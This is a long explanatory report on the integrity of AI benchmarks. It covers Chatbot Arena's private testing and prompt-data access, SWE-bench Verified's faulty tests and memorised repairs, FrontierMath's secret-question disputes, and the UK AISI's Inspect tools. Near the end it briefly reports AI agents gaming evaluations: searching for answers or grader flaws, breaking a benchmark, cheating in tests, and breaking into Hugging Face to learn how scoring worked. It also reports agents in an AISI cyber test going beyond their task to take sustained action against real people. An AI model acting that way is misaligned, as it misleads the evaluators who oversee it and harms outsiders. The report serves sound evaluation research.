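More votes wouldn't have fixed this problem. Voters may have preferred the experimental version, in which case its score accurately measured a model that people couldn't download. The episode also shows how a developer can raise a model's Arena score by changing the style of its responses. Arena has since tried to separate style from substance. An August 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* mentions an adjustment for response style in ordinary chat, though Arena left the adjustment out of its web search ranking while it studied how style affects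 those votes.

### Who gets the voters' prompts

Developers get data as well as scores from their private variants. When a developer serves a model from its own machines, Arena has to send it each visitor's prompt to get an answer. A developer whose model runs on another company's machines doesn't automatically receive these prompts, but under the policy at the time of the study, it could ask Arena for 20 per cent of the data from its model's battles.

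*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. A further 41 fully open-source models, a stricter category, received 8.9 per cent. LMArena replied that open models' true share was 40.9 per cent and that the study had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The study's two open categories add up to 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models count as open.

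Some of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3 per cent for the start-up Reka. LMArena said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is sensible for a free chat service, but it gives leading developers the most data for staying ahead. Developers can also get more data by entering extra variants. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9 per cent with one variant to 19.4 per cent with three.

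To measure the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the amount of training the same but took 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the examples from Arena battles. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users.

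| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If human voters had the same preferences as GPT-4o, the rise in win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale, far more than luck could add. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a static test without human votes, so it can't show how much the model would have gained on Arena. The objection is fair, though ArenaHard's rankings of existing models agree closely with Arena's.

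The researchers take the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting. They may be right, but practice at answering open-ended questions could also make a chatbot more useful without raising its score on a multiple-choice test. People would have to compare the three copies on ordinary work to find out. Either kind of improvement would help the developer on Arena.

Recent prompts are particularly valuable because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word among those it received in January. Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts in July 2025, and the filter now removes about a tenth of all votes. A developer can still use the remaining prompts to learn what voters tend to ask.

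### Models that stop competing

Arena can't keep showing every old model, but the researchers found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models while officially listing only 47 as retired. Open-weight models were slightly more likely to be dropped than closed ones, at 88 per cent against 80.

Removing models can distort the ranking because the mix of prompts changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. If Arena had retired a model with excellent Russian in 2023, when very few visitors wrote in Russian, the model's score would still reflect mostly English conversations. It would therefore rank too low against newer models that voters had tested in both languages.

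The study illustrated this with a simulation of four models and two kinds of task. When one model was removed halfway through, just as the second kind of task became common, the order of all four changed. The simulation shows that removing a model can cause ranking errors, but it does not estimate how large those errors were on Arena.

### What Arena changed

LMArena denied having an unstated policy on private tests. It pointed to a March 2024 post in which LMSYS (2024) described working with developers on "preview testing" of their latest models, so outsiders could have known that private testing took place. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly in future that every developer could test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

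The Cohere researchers asked for five changes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, in a version from October 2026, meets some of them:

| What the researchers asked for | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score | Only the developer sees the private results |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, if Arena has capacity |
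| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No quotas, but some reasons for retiring a model |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

In response to the Llama 4 episode, Arena also requires a developer that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two models differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

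Since 18 September 2025, Arena has labelled the score of any anonymously tested model "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after release. LMArena first proposed the label only for launches with more than ten variants tested in parallel, so the final rule covers more models. But the original proposal required 2,000 fresh votes, while the current rules require only "enough". The label also doesn't show how many variants the developer tested.

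Arena now publishes the code that calculates the ranking, along with a fraction of the votes. This lets outsiders check much of the calculation, but not the selection that happens before a model is public. Since July 2025 the calculation has given less weight to battles between models that appear often, which should limit the effect of unequal sampling on scores but doesn't change who receives the prompts.

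### From university project to company

Arena also became a business in the year of the dispute, when its organisers set up a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in April 2025, according to Contrary Research. The next month, the company announced $100 million from investors led by the venture capital firm a16z and the University of California's investment office, Chowdhry (2025) reported in *LMArena*. In its own announcement, LMArena promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space".

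Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025. AI developers and other companies pay according to how many battles, votes and prompts they use, according to Sacra. Arena's annualised revenue was $30 million in January 2026, when it announced another $150 million of investment. Annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised a further $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double January's.

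The money helps Arena give visitors free access to models that it often has to pay for itself. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the developers Arena ranks are among its customers. When customers pay by volume, a strict limit on private tests could reduce Arena's income. There is no evidence that Arena has sold places on the ranking, and doing so would endanger the reputation it depends on. The subtler risk is that Arena will be slow to adopt rules its best customers dislike.

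Arena has also begun to rely less on votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking for agents that uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files or have to correct the model. A friendly manner may help a model less on these measures, but they have measurement problems of their own. In October Arena changed one score because its rules had counted successful commands as failures.

### Manipulation by voters and entrants

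The organisers permit private testing, but an open ranking is also vulnerable to people who vote in bad faith. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's position.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues examined three kinds of manipulation in *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026). People can vote strategically instead of for the better answer, choose prompts that suit a favoured model, or submit extra models that alter the comparison between others. The researchers tested these methods on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, and for ethical reasons did not try them on the live ranking.

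| Manipulation | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Strategic voting | 15 to 20 places, depending on the method |
| Strategic prompting | 15 places |
| Strategic model submission | 15 places |
| Prompting and submission combined | 45 places |

These are the largest gains for any model. Submitting extra models usually raised the favoured model by only one to seven places. With prompting and submission combined, only nine models rose by more than ten places. The easiest models to move had many rivals with slightly higher scores, so a small gain in points moved them up several places.

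The largest rises from voting and prompting also required up to 10,000 added votes, about a tenth of the dataset. Fleisig and colleagues found that the effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million, so a similar attack there might require around 500,000 added votes. Its specialised rankings, such as those for coding and search, are closer in size to the test data, so they are more exposed to such attacks. The test data also dates from mid-2024, before Arena introduced a filter in September 2025 to remove votes from people with abnormal voting patterns.

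Such filters are much less useful against strategic prompting, because each vote can be an honest judgement of the two answers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by language or subject and giving the groups equal weight, so that a large number of prompts of one kind can't dominate the ranking. Against strategic voting, they suggest requiring people to log in, looking for voters who consistently help the same model, and discouraging people from skipping large numbers of battles.

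To prevent manipulation through extra entries, a platform can refuse to accept many similar models at once. The researchers also tried a version of Bradley-Terry that gives more weight to wins by strong models. This version cut the largest gain from extra entries from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Strategic submission is the manipulation most relevant to private testing, because large developers have many models to enter. Fleisig and colleagues found no proof that any developer had used it deliberately. But when they removed one company's models from the data, the remaining models sometimes moved a few places relative to one another, so the choice of entrants can affect the ranking without anyone intending it.

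### Does Arena favour large developers?

Private testing probably does favour large companies, because they have more versions to test and more staff to learn from the results. This is less sinister than the 27 private variants might make it seem, since any developer may submit private models. LMArena said it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, although at least four of Cohere's were part of the study. That weakens the charge that Arena simply chose its favourites.

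An advantage gained by luck should mostly disappear as new votes arrive. Access to prompts and repeated testing gives a developer a more lasting advantage, because it can learn what Arena's visitors ask and which answers they like. A company with 27 unfinished models can also use their scores to decide what to release, an option that a university lab with one finished model doesn't have.

Small developers still benefit from Arena. It ranks their models alongside those of the largest companies and provides free comparisons by real people, which would be expensive for small developers to arrange themselves. Raman and colleagues also found that developers who trailed on Arena tended to catch up, so unequal access hasn't stopped the ranking from changing. But nobody has shown what the ranking would look like if all developers had the same number of private tests and the same data.

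Arena could answer part of this question from its own records. For every released model, it could publish how many variants the developer tested, the winning variant's private score, and that variant's score from fresh votes alone. The average drop from the private score to the fresh score would show how much of the gain was luck. The real gain from choosing would be the difference between the chosen variants' fresh scores and the average private scores of all the developers' variants.

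## SWE-bench Verified and the case for secret test questions

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Programs grade the repairs, so a friendly tone doesn't improve a model's score, as it can on Arena. The benchmark came out in 2023, and anyone can read its tasks, tests and the human programmers' solutions. OpenAI published a cleaned-up selection called SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a leading model. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

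### From a repaired bug to a test

Users of open-source projects report problems in public posts called issues. A programmer answers an issue with a pull request, which contains the changed code and usually some new tests. SWE-bench is a collection of 2,294 such repairs from 12 Python projects.

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its login function queried the database even when the visitor had given no username. A programmer fixed this by adding two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. The model gets Django's code as it stood just before that repair, along with the text of the issue, and has to write its own fix.

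The harness then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen:

1. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. In this case, a test could attempt a login without a username and require that the database receive no queries.
2. Others passed before the repair and should still pass. They would catch a fix that broke ordinary logins.

The model gets credit only if every test passes. This avoids comparing the wording of repairs, since two repairs can look different and both work. But the score's reliability then depends on how well the tests match the issue.

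In the original SWE-bench, the tests were often a poor match for the issues. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some tests rejected correct repairs, some issues were too vague, and some tests failed for unrelated reasons such as the Python version. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three judging each one independently, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

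### The scaffold's share of the score

A large project has too much code to fit in a prompt, so the model needs a scaffold that lets it search the code, open and edit files, and run commands. Entrants can choose their own scaffold, which can also make several attempts at a repair. If a model fixes a certain bug half the time, three independent attempts will include a working fix 87.5 per cent of the time. The real gain is smaller because the scaffold has to pick the right attempt without access to the hidden tests.

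A developer can raise its score by changing the scaffold instead of the model, and customers who use the model in a different scaffold may never see the benefit. Running every model in the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which presents a newer coding benchmark, did this with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A shared scaffold can still favour some models, as a shared harness can.

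### Correct repairs that fail

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
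|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for things the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faulty tasks | 59.4% | 82 |

In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a function called something else fails because the tests can't start. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original programmer had fixed three issues in one pull request. The model sees only one of these issues, but the tests cover all three.

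The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, and the best model was already within three points of that. A higher score is possible, since OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" and a model can guess a required function name. The audit also covered only tasks that o3 had trouble solving, so it would mostly have missed the opposite fault, tests so lax that they accept a bad repair.

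### Remembering the repair

A model can also pass a faulty test if it remembers what the human programmer did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django might have added such a setting around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned this from later versions of Django or their release notes.

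Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous half-year. Older models may have solved some of the same tasks, so memory may not account for the whole rise. But the leading models' scores are so close that remembering a few dozen repairs can change their ranking.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for 15 turns to draw out any prior knowledge of it. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line Django repair from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited the repair for another task, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published selected examples without saying how often this happened. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for that in the strongest cases.

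In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recall benchmark tasks. They showed models an issue piece by piece, without the code, and human experts judged whether the replies contained details that weren't in the prompt. Every model they tested showed some recall on more than 65 per cent of the tasks, and recalled parts of the repair or its tests on more than 18 per cent.

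The 18 per cent is the stronger evidence. The larger figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which a programmer who knows Django can often do from a description. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study by Liang and colleagues, in which models named the right file up to 76 per cent of the time on Verified, but also up to 53 per cent on projects outside it.

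To test how much familiarity with the projects helps, Chen and colleagues disguised them by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code within files, and rewriting the code near each bug so that it behaved the same way. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translated the model's commands back into the original names, so the usual tests could still grade the repair. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them the most.

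Strange names could make any task harder, so the researchers applied the same disguise to tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks. They used only tasks created after the models' release. The disguise didn't lower scores on these tasks, though the models took more steps to finish them. Familiarity is therefore the most likely explanation for the drop on Verified.

More than four-fifths of the extra steps on Verified went into navigating the code. The models may therefore remember more about the layout of famous projects than about exact repairs. Knowing Django's layout helps a company that works with Django, but not one whose code has never been public.

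### A shrinking effect, or a growing one?

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to identify the contaminated tasks individually. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so the method infers it in two stages:

1. It asks the model to complete lines that recur in a project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. If the model completes enough of them, it has probably trained on the project.
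2. It checks whether the human repair was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If so, the model has probably seen it.

The method wrongly flagged fewer than one in ten clean tasks when tested on three models with public training data. Wu and colleagues then removed the flagged tasks from the results of the ten best entries on Verified. On tasks estimated to take a person one to four hours, scores fell by more than 20 per cent, so a score of 50 would drop below 40.

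The effect fell from about 40 per cent in 2023 to 5 per cent in 2025, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models are much better at unfamiliar problems. OpenAI concluded nearly the opposite, that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark".

Both could be right. A strong model can solve most of the tasks without remembering anything, so removing the contaminated ones barely changes its average. The last few points may still come from faulty tasks that are very hard to pass without having seen the answer. The filtering also has a weakness, because for recent models it mostly leaves tasks whose fixes were replaced by later programmers. Code that needs repeated rewriting may be harder to fix in the first place, which would lower scores even if no model had memorised anything.

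### What openness caused and what it revealed

The tests would have been just as faulty in a secret benchmark, but people found the faults because this one was open. OpenAI didn't create SWE-bench, yet it could review the tasks and publish a better selection. Aleithan and colleagues, also cited in *Cross-Context Verification*, read through successful repairs and found that in 32.67 per cent of them the issue or its comments had already revealed the solution. OpenAI competes on the benchmark it wants others to abandon, but anyone can check its claims about the pylint and sympy tasks by looking them up.

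Openness did distort the results by letting models memorise repairs, but this was mostly the openness of Django and the other projects rather than that of the benchmark. Wu and colleagues examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found more than 85 per cent of the underlying projects in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. The repairs were public before anyone built a benchmark from them. If SWE-bench's makers had kept their list of tasks secret, developers would still have trained models on the answers without knowing which ones the benchmark used.

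Publishing the list made things somewhat worse because it let developers aim at these particular tasks and spread the solutions through discussions and copies. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test data and including canary strings, unique markers that help developers filter the material out of their training data. Both measures depend on developers' cooperation.

Verified remains in use, though OpenAI has switched to SWE-bench Pro. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro's tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model recalled a complete fix. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic's notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening Verified, Pro and a multilingual version for signs of memorisation, and leaving suspect tasks out of the headline scores. This is better than ignoring the problem, but if each developer removes the tasks its own model remembers, their headline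 scores no longer come from the same test.

### A sealed examination

If public answers are the problem, one remedy is to write new questions and hide them until the test is over. The LLM Olympiad that Cruz and Aji propose takes this further than a normal private test, because it would hide even the kinds of task. It would run roughly as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including time limits, permitted tools and how much text a model may read and write.
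2. Outsiders propose problems. By default, people who do so can't enter a model in the same round.
3. A small committee chooses the problems, locks them in an encrypted file and publishes its hash, a short code computed from the file. If anyone later changed a question, the code would no longer match.
4. Each developer commits to one version of its model, and the organisers run every entry with the same limits.
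5. The organisers publish the scores, and within a few weeks the questions and code.

A developer could still try 27 versions in private, but it couldn't use scores on the real questions to choose between them. The last step lets outsiders look for mistakes in the answer key, which a permanently secret test doesn't allow. If the organisers discover a scoring error during the event, they have to announce it and rerun every entry.

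The protection is weaker for closed models, which run on their developers' machines. The organisers couldn't rule out that a developer was serving a different version from the one promised or had connected the model to hidden tools. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few questions to detect changes, and listing closed models separately from open-weight ones. They also concede that a small exam may reward whichever skills the committee chose. Their pilot would have only five to ten kinds of task, with 100 to 500 questions each.

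The biggest drawback is probably that each set of questions can be used only once. After publication it is as exposed as SWE-bench, and comparing next year's scores with this year's requires assuming that the two exams were equally hard.

The closest thing to a sealed exam is a series of mathematics tests by First Proof. In its third round, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems between 2 and 5 October. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions, and on 14 October the organisers published the problems, solutions, referees' reports and logs. Unlike in the Olympiad, everyone knew the subject in advance, and entrants could bring their own scaffolds.

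OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems alone for $36, while ProofCouncil, a scaffold that runs on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. With only ten problems, that difference could easily be luck. Even if ProofCouncil solved the same seven and two more, when two equally good systems differ on two problems, one of them solves both half the time. The result is much clearer for the one system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, because every solution it submitted contained major errors.

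Assigning three expert graders to every problem also takes far more labour than most benchmark teams can supply. SWE-bench's tests are flawed, but they can grade a repair without anyone reading it.

### Firms that run the tests themselves

Commercial testing firms offer a more permanent arrangement. Vals AI tests models on professional work such as law and finance, and keeps many of its questions private. Artificial Analysis relies heavily on published benchmarks but runs them itself, with the same settings for every model. This stops developers from choosing flattering settings, but it can't remove contamination from questions that are already public.

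Both firms sell evaluation services to companies, and their customers can include the developers they rank. Arena has the same conflict of interest, though its votes come from outside the company. A reader who suspects a private test of favouring a customer can't rerun it to check.

A developer can pay for an evaluation without getting a good result. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that the developer xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch kept the right to publish whatever it found, and it published a score of 2 per cent on the hardest problems. It also reported that technical errors had left Grok 4 without answers to eight of the 48 problems.

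### FrontierMath and the question of who can see the test

A more serious dispute about FrontierMath concerned OpenAI, which had paid for the problems. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its sponsor, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose it. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing its o3 model, which had a record score on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know who was paying for them.

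Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the questions and all the solutions except those to a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch could test anyone's model on the problems, but it couldn't show them to another developer without OpenAI's written permission.

OpenAI, which had just announced a record score, therefore had access to most of the test, while Google and Anthropic had none. The main safeguard against OpenAI training on it was a "verbal agreement", as an Epoch representative called it in a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on held-out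 problems.

Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would see even the held-out questions. The objection has some force, because a developer that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them or train its model on the same narrow topics. It can also use the problems with known solutions to choose between versions of a model, which is less obviously wrong but is something its rivals could not do.

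Secret test questions can distort competition more than public ones when only one developer has access to them. Every developer can train on SWE-bench, so contamination may inflate all their scores, but only one developer had the opportunity to train on FrontierMath.

### What the held-out problems showed

Epoch later reported how two of OpenAI's models did on Tiers 1 to 3, the benchmark's main set, and on Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems. By then OpenAI had all the questions in Tiers 1 to 3, but it had neither the questions nor the solutions for the held-out part of Tier 4.

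| Model and tier | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence of overfitting in the first row's results. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that neither gap in the other two rows was statistically significant.

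These results are less reassuring than they sound, because they are consistent with both a large advantage and none. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others. The margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from 25 points higher on those problems to 5 points lower.

In Tier 4 the gap is reversed, with higher scores on the held-out problems, which would be odd if OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see. But the two groups may not be equally hard. If they were equally hard, a split as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. If the held-out problems are easier, they could hide an advantage on the problems OpenAI could see.

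Comparing several developers' models on both groups would avoid this problem. Suppose a rival without access also scored about 18 per cent on the first group and 50 per cent on the second. The gap would then come from the problems, and OpenAI's access would have made little difference. If the rival scored 5 and 50 per cent, OpenAI's higher score on the first group would need an explanation. Epoch's two announcements give separate scores for the two groups only for OpenAI's models.

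Secret questions can also leak to whoever hosts the model, as a company's private test cases can. For data security, Epoch ran a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's machines, which was possible because the model's weights are open. For a closed model, Epoch has to trust the developer or a company that hosts the model for the developer.

Even a secret question may have a published answer. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

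### Errors in a secret answer key

Errors in FrontierMath's problems turned out to matter more than the dispute over access, which drew most of the attention. Epoch AI had once known of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of the problems, and had assumed 10 per cent to be cautious. In May 2026 it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third.

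The final count of faulty problems was higher still. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the new version of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42 per cent. OpenAI's audit had found faults in 16 per cent of SWE-bench Verified.

The two audits used different methods and standards, so the comparison doesn't prove that secrecy caused the difference. But secrecy very likely delayed the corrections, because few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could read the secret problems, whereas any student could have noticed that a pylint test required a function that wasn't named in the issue.

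According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose after the correction, but the ranking stayed much the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. OpenAI's privileged access evidently hadn't secured it first place, though it may still have given the company an unfair advantage.

By September the question had lost much of its practical importance. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, which would mean missing one of the 41 unpublished problems. At scores that high, the test can hardly separate the best models. OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark when Epoch released the second version, and nobody seems to have shown whether it trained on the problems.

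The announcement of Astra also shows how much readers depend on whoever reports the scores when a test is secret. Fortune (2026) compared saved copies of OpenAI's page and found that the company had briefly changed the FrontierMath scores it listed for its own GPT-5.6 Sol and for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The changes made Astra look significantly better than both. Readers could compare the numbers with other published scores, but they couldn't run the problems themselves.

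Epoch has since adopted fairer terms for a newer benchmark, Open Problems. It consists of maths problems that nobody had solved when it was released, so there was no answer key for a sponsor to see. A program checks each proposed solution, and Epoch AI promises in its *FrontierMath* announcement to sell access to these programs to everyone on the same terms, with no exclusive deals. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported the work with a grant. The drawback of this design is that Epoch removes each problem once someone solves it, so the benchmark doesn't produce a score for comparing models.

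### When the model goes looking for the answer

Secret questions protect a test against developers preparing their models for it in advance, but an agent that can run commands and search the web may still find the answer, or a weakness in the grader, during the test. *SWE Atlas* therefore reviewed the models' tool calls to check whether any model had looked up the solution.

Graders that run code can accept wrong solutions because they check only whether the code passes their tests. Some of the Open Problems require a method that works for every whole number, but the grading program can try only a sample. A method that worked on the sample would pass even if it failed on other numbers. Epoch AI has promised to report such cases and repair the programs where it can. Stewart (2026) mentions in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break another Epoch AI test, its board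 game benchmark.

The British government's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that models had cheated in some of its tests. OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and the evaluator METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

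## Inspect, the British government's open evaluation tools

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for dangerous abilities, in some cases before developers release them. In May 2024 it published Inspect, the software it uses to run many of these tests. That November it launched Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that anyone can run with Inspect. AISI doesn't sell models, so it has less reason than OpenAI to favour a particular developer. It keeps many of its own questions secret, but it publishes far more about its methods than the US government, which in 2026 withheld the entire text of its framework for reviewing leading models.

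### Why AISI opened its tools

JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, wanted governments, researchers and AI companies to share a technical foundation for testing models, according to AISI. Allaire writes in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the collection was needed because many organisations had each written their own versions of the same benchmarks. As a result, work was duplicated, the code got no outside review and people ran fewer tests than they wanted. Agent benchmarks were especially slow to set up, but Inspect Evals let people run several of them, including SWE-bench, with a single command.

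AISI built the Inspect Evals collection with Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that later maintained it. Art O'Cathain, an AISI software engineer, told Arcadia Impact that bug reports and requests from the collection's users had guided AISI's work on Inspect itself.

More than 50 people had contributed code to Inspect by November 2024, and more than 240 by June 2026. Over the same period, Inspect Evals grew from dozens of tests to more than 200.

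### One agent test from start to finish

Inspect would run the SWE-bench task about Django's login function like this:

1. The dataset supplies the task. Inspect loads one sample, which contains the text of the issue and the information needed to grade a repair.
2. Inspect starts a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds the old Django code.
3. The solver, which in an agent test is the scaffold, sends the issue to the model with a list of tools. When the model asks to open a file or run a command, Inspect does so in the sandbox and sends back the output. This continues until the model submits a repair or reaches a limit.
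4. The scorer, Inspect's name for the grader, runs the hidden tests in the sandbox and records a pass or a fail.
5. Inspect saves a log of the settings, the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the score.

Inspect's online catalogue lists 500 samples for SWE-bench Verified, so a full run repeats these steps at least 500 times. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) recommends 100 gigabytes of free disk space for the collection, and some agent tests need up to 32 gigabytes of memory.

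Because the parts are separate, a researcher can run every model with the same solver, or keep the model and change the solver to see how much the solver affects the score. The separation also means that a benchmark's name doesn't fully identify a test. The catalogue has two versions of DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data science problems. The model writes an answer directly in one version and works as an agent in the other. The catalogue also has two versions of SWE-bench Pro with the same 731 tasks. One blocks access to GitHub and to the project's history, where an agent might find the finished repair. A developer could report a score from either version as its "SWE-bench Pro" result.

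A sandbox protects the outside world only if its operator restricts what agents can reach from it. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access to give them the same tools as a real attacker. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

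### Who uses Inspect

The best-documented users are other evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, retired its own harness after trying Inspect for three months. It said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR calls Inspect central to its work and has built an open platform on it for running tests in the cloud.

AISI says other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools. Michael Schmatz, a member of AISI's technical staff, wrote that CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, had based its version of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals.

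It is harder to tell how much developers use Inspect. Allaire wrote in 2024 that "frontier labs" had contributed to it, but didn't name them. A company that contributes code presumably finds Inspect useful, but may not use it to produce its published scores or to decide whether a model is ready for release.

Testing agents at scale takes much more than a harness. AISI's Engineering Playbook, released on 18 June 2026, describes the rest of its platform and links to the parts of the code that AISI has made public.

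| Part of the Playbook | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing repeatable tests with Inspect |
| Isolate | Choosing stronger containment for riskier tests |
| Connect | Recording calls to model providers and controlling their cost |
| Run | Giving researchers machines, data and computing power |
| Scale | Hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers |

An organisation can adopt one part or copy the whole design. AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation otherwise has to build this infrastructure from scratch, so the Playbook could save a new institute a lot of engineering. The institute would still have to pay for computers and persuade developers to give it early access to their models.

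### Can users trust the contributed tests?

Volunteers wrote many of the tests in Inspect Evals, often by adapting code that researchers had released with a paper. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) explains how Arcadia Impact checked the tests. Groups of five to ten engineers worked for five weeks under a project manager. Each volunteer wrote a plan for the manager and a colleague to review, and volunteers then checked each other's code in pairs.

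Contributors also ran a leading model on the new version and compared its score with a published one. If the scores differed by more than 5 per cent, they had to find out why. Differences this large were fairly common, because the benchmark's creators hadn't published details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

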